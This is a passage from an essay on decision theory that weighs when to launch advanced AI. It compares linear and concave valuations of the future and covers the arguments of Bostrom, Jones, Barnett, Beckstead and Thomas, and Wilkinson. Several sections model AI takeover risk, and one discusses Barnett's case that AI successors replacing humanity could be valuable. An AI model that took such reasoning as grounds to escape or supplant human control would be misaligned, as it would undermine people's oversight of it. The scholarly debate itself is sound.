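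Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work uses a concave curve for how much people gain from consumption. As a society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives and survival becomes more valuable, so the society is willing to give up more for safety. If the curve bends enough, the yearly risk can rise at first and later fall fast enough for humanity to have a lasting future. Someone could accept all of this and hold either a linear or a concave view of how the future's value grows with the number of galaxies it includes. A stronger bend in the consumption curve also makes growth safer, which is a reason for speed.

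### If the danger never ends

Delay seems to lose little value only if the future is very long. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether people who believe existential risk is high are entitled to assume that. He argues that, across a range of assumptions, high risk makes reducing the danger less important, because a civilisation that survives one threat would soon fall to another. People who believe risk is high usually think this makes reducing it astronomically important. To defend that view, they need the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level. Thorstad finds this hypothesis poorly supported.

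If the risk stays at 0.1% a year forever, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years. One year is then a thousandth of the expected future, which is five million times the share in Ord's calculation. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about ten years, rather than tens of millions. This seems to give someone with a linear view a strong reason to hurry after all.

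The figure of one in a thousand is right, but the timing model already includes it. If humanity survives another year of waiting and then launches, it can expect the same 1,000 years afterwards as if it had launched today. The only loss is the 0.1% chance of dying during the extra year, so subtracting another thousandth for the lost year would count the same loss twice. The best wait in the earlier example is still 23 years on both linear and concave views, because the future after a launch has the same range of possible lengths whenever it begins. The loss would be greater only if humanity were due to end on a fixed date, regardless of when it launched.

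Persistent risk limits what a launch can achieve. Ord calculates that even at the speed of light it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the accessible galaxies, and a civilisation with a 0.1% yearly chance of ending would almost certainly never get there. A year after the launch might then be only modestly more valuable than a year before it. If successful AI doubled the value of each later year, each year spent waiting would have half the value of a later one, and the best wait on a linear view would rise from 23 years to about 30.

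There is also a good chance that the risk won't persist at this level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one reason to expect a decline, which is that richer societies pay for safety, and they believe this argument withstands Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, raises doubts about the 0.1% figure itself, which comes from the economist Nicholas Stern. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks it is at least ten times too high. Suppose we find 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 0.005% at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one, so nearly all of our chance of lasting that long comes from the possibility that Ng is right. Averaged over the two rates, humanity's expected survival time is 5,500 years, more than five times what Stern's rate alone implies.

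Once background risk is uncertain, the best wait depends on the value curve. In a new version of the earlier AI project, background risk is either 0.1% or 0.01% a year, with equal probability, and the rate is the same before and after the launch. Only the years after the launch count, and each uses the same amount of resources. The best wait is about 40 years if value is proportional to the total used, 35 years if it is proportional to the square root of that total, and 29 years on a bounded view in which value reaches its ceiling soon after success. The person with the linear view waits longest because most of the value they expect lies in the safer world, where another year of testing gives up very little of that value.

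## Which views do favour building advanced AI quickly, and is linearity the reason?

Valuing cosmic resources linearly gives people very little reason to hurry, but some careful writers argue for building advanced AI soon. Most of them are concerned about people alive today, who will all die, most within a few decades, unless medicine improves enormously. Advanced AI might bring about that improvement. This argument is strongest on a person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway, and gives no weight to creating extra people.

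### An operation for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the most detailed case for building advanced AI quickly. In his 2003 astronomical waste argument, Bostrom counted all future lives, but here he counts only the people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a potentially fatal operation.

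He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) today and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people of that age in rich countries die each year, and at that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

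(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%.

The answer depends on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The figure shows only when a launch raises average life expectancy under these assumptions. It doesn't account for who gains and who loses, or whether a person's thousandth year matters as much as their fiftieth. Bostrom has told readers that he doesn't mean it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he warns in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

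The comparison with never launching is also artificial, because people could wait while researchers make the system safer. In his next model, each person has a yearly chance of dying m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

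If the risk is already below this level, launching at once is best for people alive today. The table applies his formula to several starting risks and rates of progress.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 9 years | 3.9 years |
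| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

The percentages at the top are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% down to 45%. When research is slow, waiting is often pointless because the deaths during the wait outweigh the gain in safety. When research is fast, most of the work is soon done, so waiting longer adds little. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

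The rule is almost the same as in the earlier timing model, which balanced AI risk against background risk, but the risk from waiting is different. In the earlier example, a year's delay meant a 0.1% chance that humanity would end. Here it means a 2.5% chance that any given person dies, and on a person-affecting view, later births don't make up for that death.

### When extra years matter less

The calculation so far assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives this way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He therefore also tries a concave curve, on which value is proportional to life-years raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics.

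This changes little. In the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years of life, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 93%, and it would still be 83% if value rose only with the square root of life-years. 1,400 years is so much longer than 40 that it is still worth far more under a moderately concave curve.

The same is true when people can choose the launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Suppose also, as Bostrom does in much of the paper, that life after a successful launch is twice as good and that people discount later years by 3% a year. His formulas then give a best wait of 6.7 years if value is linear in discounted life-years and about 8.4 years on the concave curve. The risk people accept at launch is 25% in the linear case and 21% in the concave case.

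A ceiling on the value of a life would make more difference. Bostrom considers the view that living beyond about seventy years adds little value. Young people would then have much to lose from an early launch and little to gain from extra centuries, and he accepts that the best launch date would be considerably later. He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to keep living, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

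He suggests building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because he expects safety research to advance most quickly once researchers have the finished system to study. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways that a badly run pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban.

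The case for speed would weaken if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for safer AI would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today.

### Whose preferences count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's analysis reckless. He objects that Bostrom looks only at people alive today, and mostly at how long and how well they live, although many of them also care about what happens after their deaths. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but it's hard to believe that many would accept a 90% risk.

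Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticised. Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He has said in discussion that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view. Studying one part at a time is legitimate, but many readers will take the paper's comparison of AI to surgery as a claim about what humanity should do, and that also depends on the other parts.

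Even slight concern for later generations can greatly lengthen the best wait before launching advanced AI. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and no discounting, people alive today do best by waiting about 9 years, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk would be 6%.

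Häggström's other main objection is that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a patient choosing an operation, a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people. This objection does not depend on how quickly the value of extra years levels off.

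### Richer lives and longer lives

The Stanford economist Chad Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. The curve in his model describes how much wellbeing a person gets from consumption, meaning the goods and services they use.

In his simplest model, consumption per person grows by 10% for each year that society uses an advanced AI, and each year of use also carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says openly that he made up the risk figure. Let u(c) be a person's wellbeing at consumption *c*, and u′(c) the extra wellbeing from one more unit. Society should stop using the AI when

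u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = growth rate / risk = 10% / 1% = 10

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is now about 6, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Growth is therefore worth some danger at first. As people get richer, survival matters more to them, so the ratio rises until it reaches 10.

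How quickly it climbs depends on a number γ, which sets how sharply the curve bends, as θ did in the earlier discussion of risk and growth.

| Curvature in consumption, γ | Best time to use the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side would be 5, which is below 6, so in all three cases society should never start. If wellbeing rose in proportion to consumption, however, society would never stop, because each extra year would raise expected wellbeing even as the chance that anyone survived to enjoy it fell towards zero. Linearity in consumption would therefore be a powerful reason for haste, but hardly anyone believes in it, since a second car adds less to wellbeing than the first.

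Jones then changes the model so that society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He calculates the largest risk worth taking for 10% growth or for immediate infinite consumption, with and without a halving of the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
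|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth adds little, because the utility of wealth has an upper limit. Longer lives avoid this limit because they add good years instead of making each year slightly better.

We can check the size of this effect by hand. Jones discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year on top of the death rate. At the present death rate of 1%, a constant level of wellbeing has a total weight of 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises the weight to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25% chance of losing everything would bring the expected weight back down to 50, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of up to 25%, even for people who gained nothing from extra wealth.

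Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's own chance of dying is the same. Jones admits that many people think risking extinction is worse and might accept less risk than his model allows. If the two are equivalent, then in Bostrom's simplest model, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would just break even. Hardly anyone would want that, even if they didn't know whether they would be among the survivors.

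### When lives add up

Unlike Bostrom, Jones includes people who will be born later, though he discounts their wellbeing. When he discounts it less, extinction destroys more value, so he accepts much less risk if AI's only benefit is to make people richer. At γ = 2, the largest risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%.

If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses and the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with so little discounting this multiplies the total weight of future life by eleven. Jones gives a simpler example to show that the result doesn't depend on endless growth. If the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to bring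 this about.

A linear view of the future does affect the answer here, even though each person's wellbeing is concave in consumption. Someone who valued the future by the square root of total wellbeing would accept only a 29% risk, and someone for whom the future's value was already near its maximum would accept almost none.

The 50% figure also assumes that society must take the risk now or give up longer lives forever. If society could get the same life-extending medicine a century later at much lower risk, anyone who gave equal weight to all future generations would wait, because a century is a tiny part of a long future. Jones himself says that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

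### If AI successors have value too

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has questioned whether utilitarians have a good reason to delay AI. The usual case for delay combines the astronomical waste argument with the claim that researchers could use the time to make AI safer. Barnett replies that an asteroid strike could leave no civilisation behind, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation across the galaxies, with enormous numbers of minds whose lives go well.

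A utilitarian who is impartial between species should count those lives. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which isn't part of utilitarianism. He grants that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that the AIs would not be conscious or would have worse aims, but says people rarely make that case in detail.

Let *a* be the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of a human-run one. Suppose delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by Δ and loses a share ε of the future's resources. On a linear view, ignoring other risks, delay is worthwhile when roughly

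Δ × (1 − a) > ε

By Ord's estimate, a ten-year delay loses about two parts in a billion of the future's value. If the delay also cuts the chance of takeover by one percentage point, it is worthwhile unless *a* is above 0.9999998. Even if an AI-run future were 90% as good as a human-run one, the gain from delay would be 500,000 times the loss. So Barnett is right that the argument for delay needs a premise about AI successors, but a very weak one is enough.

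His point is stronger once we add background risk. A war or an engineered disease might destroy civilisation, while a failed AI launch might leave a valuable one behind. In the earlier timing example, the best wait was 23 years if a failed launch left nothing of value. It falls to 16 years with *a* at 0.5, and to about five weeks with *a* at 0.9.

A linear view favours waiting longer here. Suppose the AIs would put a tenth as many resources to good use as humans would. The best wait is then 22 years on the linear view, 19 years on the square-root view, and zero on the bounded view used earlier, r/(r + 0.01). The waits differ because an AI takeover would lose 90% of the value on the linear view but less than 10% on the bounded view.

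Much therefore depends on how good an AI-run future would be. Barnett's critics reply that nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences, or preferences of a kind that matter morally. A thermostat also acts to bring about a result, and few people think it has interests. Barnett answers that commercial pressure will produce AIs that act much more like people than thermostats do. He adds that many of those who worry about AI accept theories on which consciousness depends on what a system computes, whatever it is made of. These are reasons to take AI minds seriously, but they don't justify confidence that *a* is close to 1. If we gave AI successors a 50% chance of having no morally important lives and a 50% chance of being as valuable as humans, *a* would average 0.5.

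Other critics say that even conscious AIs would probably want different things from humans. Children inherit genes and culture from their parents, so each generation shares many of the last one's values, and AIs may share far fewer. Barnett replies that people will train these systems on human writing, and that each human generation already gives way to others with somewhat different values. He also suspects the critics of assuming that whatever humans value is best. That is a fair challenge to someone who claims to be impartial, but a utilitarian can share the critics' worry without favouring humans. If AIs seized power to pursue aims unrelated to anyone's wellbeing, we would have no special reason to expect them to create much wellbeing.

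Barnett thinks AI civilisation could be worse than ours but could also be far better. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Its average is then 1, so someone who had to choose today would have no reason to prefer either future. But if they could learn *a* first, they could choose the human-run future when *a* is 0 and the AI-run one when it is 2, for an average of 1.5. On a linear view, it would be worth waiting a very long time for a 50% improvement.

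If *a* is above 1, preventing a takeover makes the future worse by utilitarian standards. *a* could be that high if humans would waste most of the resources they reached. It still wouldn't follow that anyone should hurry, because people could use the time to make sure the better kind of successor took over. They might also create such minds without giving up control, in which case the human-run future would contain much of the same value. A linear view makes a gamble on better successors more attractive than a concave view does. If humans would use a tenth of accessible resources well and the right AIs would use all of them well, the choice is the earlier one between a secure tenth and a chance of everything, for which the linear view has the lowest break-even probability.

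After setting aside the astronomical stakes, Barnett considers people alive today. He imagines that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. If AI-enabled medicine could otherwise have prevented the roughly 68 million deaths expected each year, the pause would let 680 million people die, about 8% of the world's population, to remove a 1% risk to everyone. This generously assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. The argument is also person-affecting, much like Bostrom's, and works only if the loss of all later human generations counts for little.

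### One curve at a time

The table below varies only the moral view, keeping the facts the same, to show what drives the case for speed. In every row, AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, background risk to humanity is 0.1% a year, and a failed launch leaves nothing of value. The rows for people alive now use Bostrom's formulas without discounting.

| Whose lives count | How value rises | Best wait | Risk at launch |
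|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | In proportion to life-years | 9 years | 19% |
| People alive now | Square root of life-years | 14 years | 11% |
| Everyone who will ever live | In proportion to cosmic resources | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone who will ever live | Square root of cosmic resources | 38 years | 0.9% |

The length of the wait depends by far the most on whose lives count. A concave view of one's own lifespan adds about five years, and a concave view of cosmic resources has no noticeable effect. Someone could hold any combination of these views. For instance, they could care little about a second century of their own life but believe that a second galaxy full of people is as good as the first.

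Neither Bostrom's case nor Barnett's appeal to people alive today depends on value being linear in cosmic resources. Jones's case for growth requires either utility that flattens very slowly as consumption rises or medicine that lengthens lives. Linearity about the whole future matters when a utilitarian accepts a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan, or gambles on AI successors that would use resources far better than we would. But someone with a linear view should take these gambles now only if they can't expect better odds later, because they lose so little by waiting.

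## Would a linear view stake a good future on a tiny chance of a vast one?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice that makes the linear view look hard to accept. One option guarantees common-sense utopia, the happy society that stays within one solar system. The other gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. They define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future.

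On the linear view, common-sense utopia is worth about 10^-22, because it uses about one of the 10^22 accessible star systems. The gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or 9 × 10^-6, which is 9 × 10^16 times as much. Someone with this view should take the gamble even if the chance of success fell from one in 100,000 to about one in 9 × 10^21. Someone whose bounded view gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 should refuse it unless the chance of success were at least 89%.

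| View | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of the gamble | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10^-22 | 9 × 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-22 |
| Bounded, high ceiling (k = 100) | 10^-20 | 9 × 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-20 |
| Square root | 10^-11 | 9 × 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-11 |
| Bounded, low ceiling | 0.8 | 9 × 10^-6 | 89% |

Three of the four rows favour the gamble, including two concave ones, so only the very low ceiling gives a reason to refuse. Forethought makes the related complaint that concave views with no ceiling still favour tiny chances of enormous value over guarantees of extremely good futures.

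Someone with a linear view could also rank the gamble higher and still refuse to take it. Forethought points out that a linear view is about how good outcomes and prospects are, so it can be combined with a moral rule against gambles of this kind. The rule would settle what to do, but it would still be odd to think that a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction is the better prospect.

### Fanaticism and the devil's trades

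Philosophers call a view fanatical if, for any guaranteed finite good and any positive probability, however small, some finite prize is large enough that that chance of it is better than the guarantee. Harris, in *Summary*, illustrates this with a donor who has £1,500. One charity would spend it on mosquito nets and probably save a life. Another wants to build computer simulations of brains that could let valuable life continue indefinitely, although the project is probably physically impossible. If the prize is large enough, a fanatical view favours the second charity.

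Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why fanaticism is difficult to reject. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by only 0.1%.

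| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like a good deal, but a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

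- Recklessness, which is almost the same as fanaticism. The last ticket, or one like it, really is better than the first.
- Timidity. At some point, a tiny loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- Intransitivity. One prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

The linear and square-root views are both reckless, since each swap multiplies the prize's value by ten on the linear view and by about three on the square-root view. A bounded view is timid. Suppose it values *r* star systems at r/(r + 0.25), which gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8. The devil starts with a guarantee of that society and offers to make it ten times larger at each swap. Someone with this view should accept the first three swaps and refuse the fourth, even if the fourth ticket offered every star system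 within reach.

The story is less of a problem for people who only want to refuse Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble. Getting from one star system to 10^22 takes only 22 tenfold swaps, which leave the chance of success at 97.8%. To bring it down to 0.001% in as many swaps, the devil would have to cut the chance by about 41% each time. Many people would accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to make a good future ten times larger but would refuse a 41% risk, and those choices are consistent. Repeated double-or-nothing bets, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried once said he would accept, make the chance of success tiny much sooner. The full paradox needs prizes that can grow without limit.

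### The costs of timidity

Timidity obviously means having to turn down one of the devil's apparently excellent deals, but Beckstead and Thomas think it has worse consequences. For example, two prospects might depend on the same coin toss. If it lands heads, the first gives ten billion years of happy life and the second gives 10^80. If it lands tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. For someone who thinks ten billion years is already close to the ceiling on value, the extra second of misery can matter more than all the extra happy years, so they should choose the first.

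Timidity also makes distant events matter to our choices, as bounded total utilitarianism does, and in more extreme ways. Suppose a galaxy that we can't affect may or may not contain many happy lives, and we have two options. The first gives a tiny chance of creating some lives, which would exist only if that galaxy is empty. The second gives a chance a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many lives, which would exist only if the galaxy is inhabited. On any timid view, there are versions of this case in which the second option is no better than the first, because it would add lives to a universe that already has many happy ones.

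People with a bounded view can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive. Another would help only a few people, and only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world's total value is already near its upper bound, so the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. A person with a bounded view may therefore choose the policy that depends on the conspiracy theory.

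Some people would rather ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas consider a threshold of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, which is also the chance of success in Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble. With that threshold, a chance slightly below 0.001% matters only for breaking ties, but a chance of 0.0011% counts in full, and a large enough prize makes it worth the risk. The difference between the two chances seems too small to justify treating them so differently. One in 100,000 is also not small enough to ignore in other settings. An engineer who found that a nuclear reactor had that chance of melting down tomorrow would shut it down.

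### The costs of recklessness

The St Petersburg gamble is an old problem for people who accept recklessness. It gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4 units, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every possible outcome is finite. Suppose someone has two independent tickets for this gamble. Whatever the first one yields, they would trade it for the unplayed second ticket. Yet the two tickets are identical, so the second can't be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some very plausible assumptions, a reckless view leads to puzzles like this even if its defender rejects the expected value rule.

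Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any given finite prize for certain, the same tiny chance of an infinite prize must be at least as good. A reckless person should then prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to a guarantee of the best finite future.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitivity, which has a large literature. The devil's story shows the problem with it. A person who thinks each ticket is better than the one before, but that the first is better than the last, will think another ticket is better whichever one they hold.

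Doubt about which moral view is right doesn't provide a safe middle position either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who applies expected utility to moral uncertainty, and gives any credence to a reckless view, must be reckless too. Suppose a person is almost sure of the bounded view with the low ceiling but gives the linear view a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If the two views agree about how much better common-sense utopia is than extinction, and we call that difference 1, the linear view adds about 9 × 10^10 to the expected value of the gamble, so the person should take it. If the views agree instead about the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, the person should refuse. As with the earlier averages across moral views, the answer depends on a choice of scale that nobody knows how to make.

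### In defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is the least bad option. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) lists four problems for anyone who rejects it.

They must turn down attractive trades, as in the devil's story. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure differently, or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For example, the earlier bounded view r/(r + 0.01) ranks such gambles inconsistently, because its break-even probability for a tenfold increase in resources is about 10% when the starting amount is small and 92% when it is large.

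Their rankings will also depend on events that nobody can now affect, including those in ancient Egypt. And they will often rank gambles differently from how they know they would if they learned more. For example, someone might prefer the safe option today while knowing that they would switch to the long shot whatever historians told them about the past.

The last problem seems especially serious to me because it doesn't rely on intuitions about enormous numbers. But it is a problem for rejecting fanaticism and doesn't support the linear view in particular, because someone who values the future by the square root of its resources is also a fanatic. Even someone who accepts fanaticism about unlimited prizes can still ask whether any prize within our reach is large enough to justify risking common-sense utopia.

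### When the expected value doesn't exist

The linear calculation so far requires every prospect to have an expected value. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that perhaps no option anyone has ever faced has one.

The Pasadena game shows how an expected value can fail to exist. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize depends on the number of tosses. The prizes get larger and alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives

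1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms approaches about 0.69 in this order, but we can make it approach any number by reordering them. Nothing about the game makes one order the right one. So the game has no expected value, and neither does any prospect that includes even a small chance of playing it.

Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of the distant future rather than this game, which nobody is likely to be offered. In the model, civilisation spreads into groups so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each group may die out or found new groups, and is at least as likely to found one as to die out. The total value of the future depends on how many groups there are, how long they last, and whether life in them is good or bad on average.

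In this kind of model, the probability of a very large future falls slowly with its size, so that a future four times as large is roughly half as likely. Each successive fourfold range of sizes therefore contributes about twice as much to the expected value as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. The negative contributions from futures full of misery also grow without limit, so the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Any mixture that includes such a prospect also has an undefined expected value, so even a one-in-a-billion credence in the model is enough to make the overall expected value undefined.

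If this is right, people with only the expected value rule to guide them can't compare any of their options. They can't use it to show that two breakfast cereals with the same effects on the future are equally good, or that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, so they can't use it to support a confident claim that one AI policy is 9 × 10^16 times as good as another.

A sufficiently concave view avoids this problem, as long as it also levels off for very bad futures. Wilkinson sees this as a surprising argument for caring about risk. The square root isn't quite concave enough for this model, because the prizes still grow fast enough to offset their falling probabilities. A fourth root would be concave enough, and any view with upper and lower bounds on value would also avoid the problem.

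Wilkinson prefers to repair the expected value rule. We list an option's outcomes from worst to best, cut off an equally probable slice at each end, and add up the value of what remains, weighted by probability. If the total approaches a fixed number as we make the slices thinner, that number is the option's value. If two options don't have values separately under this method, we can apply it to the differences between them. The repaired rule agrees with ordinary expected value wherever ordinary expected value exists, and it gives sensible answers about choosing breakfast cereal and about saving children.

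Wilkinson acknowledges that the repair has drawbacks. It breaks the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same chance of the same third option. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on this principle to define their scale from extinction to the best feasible future, so someone who adopts the repair can't freely use that scale too. Starting from the middle and cutting both ends equally may also look arbitrary, although Wilkinson replies that only this order gives the right answer for every symmetrical gamble.

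The repaired rule also leads back to fanatical advice, in a stronger form. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in the chance that valuable life survives is better than any finite benefit to people today. A linear view therefore leads either to no advice or to more extreme advice than before.

All of this depends on giving some credence to unlimited growth. Someone who is certain that civilisation can never use more than 10^22 star systems, each for a limited time, can calculate an expected value in the ordinary way, and the linear verdict on the gamble stands. Wilkinson considers whether we might know that some of these strange prospects will never arise, and thinks this is a reasonable doubt about the Pasadena game. It is a less convincing reason to rule out every model of indefinite growth, because the relevant physics is unsettled, and so we can't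 be certain of the resource limit that the linear verdict relies on.

### Does any AI plan have this form?

An AI plan would match Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble only if it risked a secure and good future, had a tiny chance of success, and was the only remaining route to something vast. No serious AI developer proposes a launch with a 99.999% chance of extinction, and no one has a guaranteed common-sense utopia to give up.

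The closest example is hypothetical. Suppose that after narrowly escaping disaster, the world's governments permanently ban advanced AI and settlement beyond the solar system, and life on Earth becomes wonderful. A small group of engineers then finds a way to launch a banned AI system. They think it has a 0.001% chance of leading to a near-best future and will otherwise kill everyone. On a linear view, launching it seems better than leaving things alone.

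Long shots that risk less than a good future are much more common. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* describes a donor who can either save one life or fund research into computers made of positronium, an electron paired with its antiparticle. The research has a tiny chance of making it possible to create arbitrarily many blissful lives. People who work on AI can face similar choices about money and careers. If a grant fails, we usually lose only the good the money could have done elsewhere.

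There are four common replies to someone who proposes a long shot on linear grounds, and some remove much more of the disagreement than others.

### A limit on the prize

The simplest reply is that the value we could gain is finite. If accessible resources amount to 10^22 star systems, nobody with a linear view should give up common-sense utopia for less than about a one in 10^22 chance of a near-best future. This blocks the later steps of the devil's chain. It also keeps a linear view from leading to fanaticism about anything we could actually bring about, because fanaticism requires unlimited potential value.

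But 0.001% is far above one in 10^22, so the limit doesn't change the disagreement about the original gamble. It removes the disagreement only for chances too small for anyone to estimate.

Speculative physics might also remove the limit. Some physicists have explored whether an advanced civilisation could create new "baby universes", though Wilkinson notes that the science is far from settled. Suppose someone thinks a method has a one-in-a-trillion chance of providing the equivalent of 10^40 star systems. On a linear view, its expected value is that of 10^28 star systems, a million times everything we now think we can reach. A linear view would then favour giving up the galaxies for that chance, by the same reasoning that favoured giving up common-sense utopia for the galaxies.

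Forethought points out that if infinite value is possible, a utilitarian might try to maximise the chance of achieving it. They would spend resources on the most promising method first and less promising ones later, so each extra galaxy would add less to the chance of success. Something similar could happen if they hoped to trade with whoever might be simulating our universe, since they would start with the most likely trading partners. Although their view is linear, they would then treat resources in practice much as someone with a concave view does. They would care less about the last galaxy, but might still risk common-sense utopia for a small chance of infinite value. Forethought adds that on some ways of representing infinite value, they would want as much of it as possible, and their view would again be linear in practice.

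### Large promises and small chances

If a stranger promises to create a trillion happy lives in return for £10, we are right to doubt it, and we should doubt a promise of a trillion trillion even more. Perhaps the probability that the stranger will keep the promise always falls fast enough to cancel the larger prize.

We can check how fast that would have to be. Suppose a plan promises a future *N* times as large as the safe one, and that its chance of success is N^(−a). The larger *a* is, the faster credibility falls as promises grow. Compared with the safe future, the plan is worth

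N^(1−a) on a linear view, and N^(1/2−a) under the square root

If *a* is above 1, people with either view should refuse, and promising a larger future makes the plan less attractive. If *a* is between 1/2 and 1, someone with a linear view should accept and someone with the square-root view should refuse. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble, *N* is about 10^22 and the chance is 10^-5, so *a* is only about 0.23 and both should accept.

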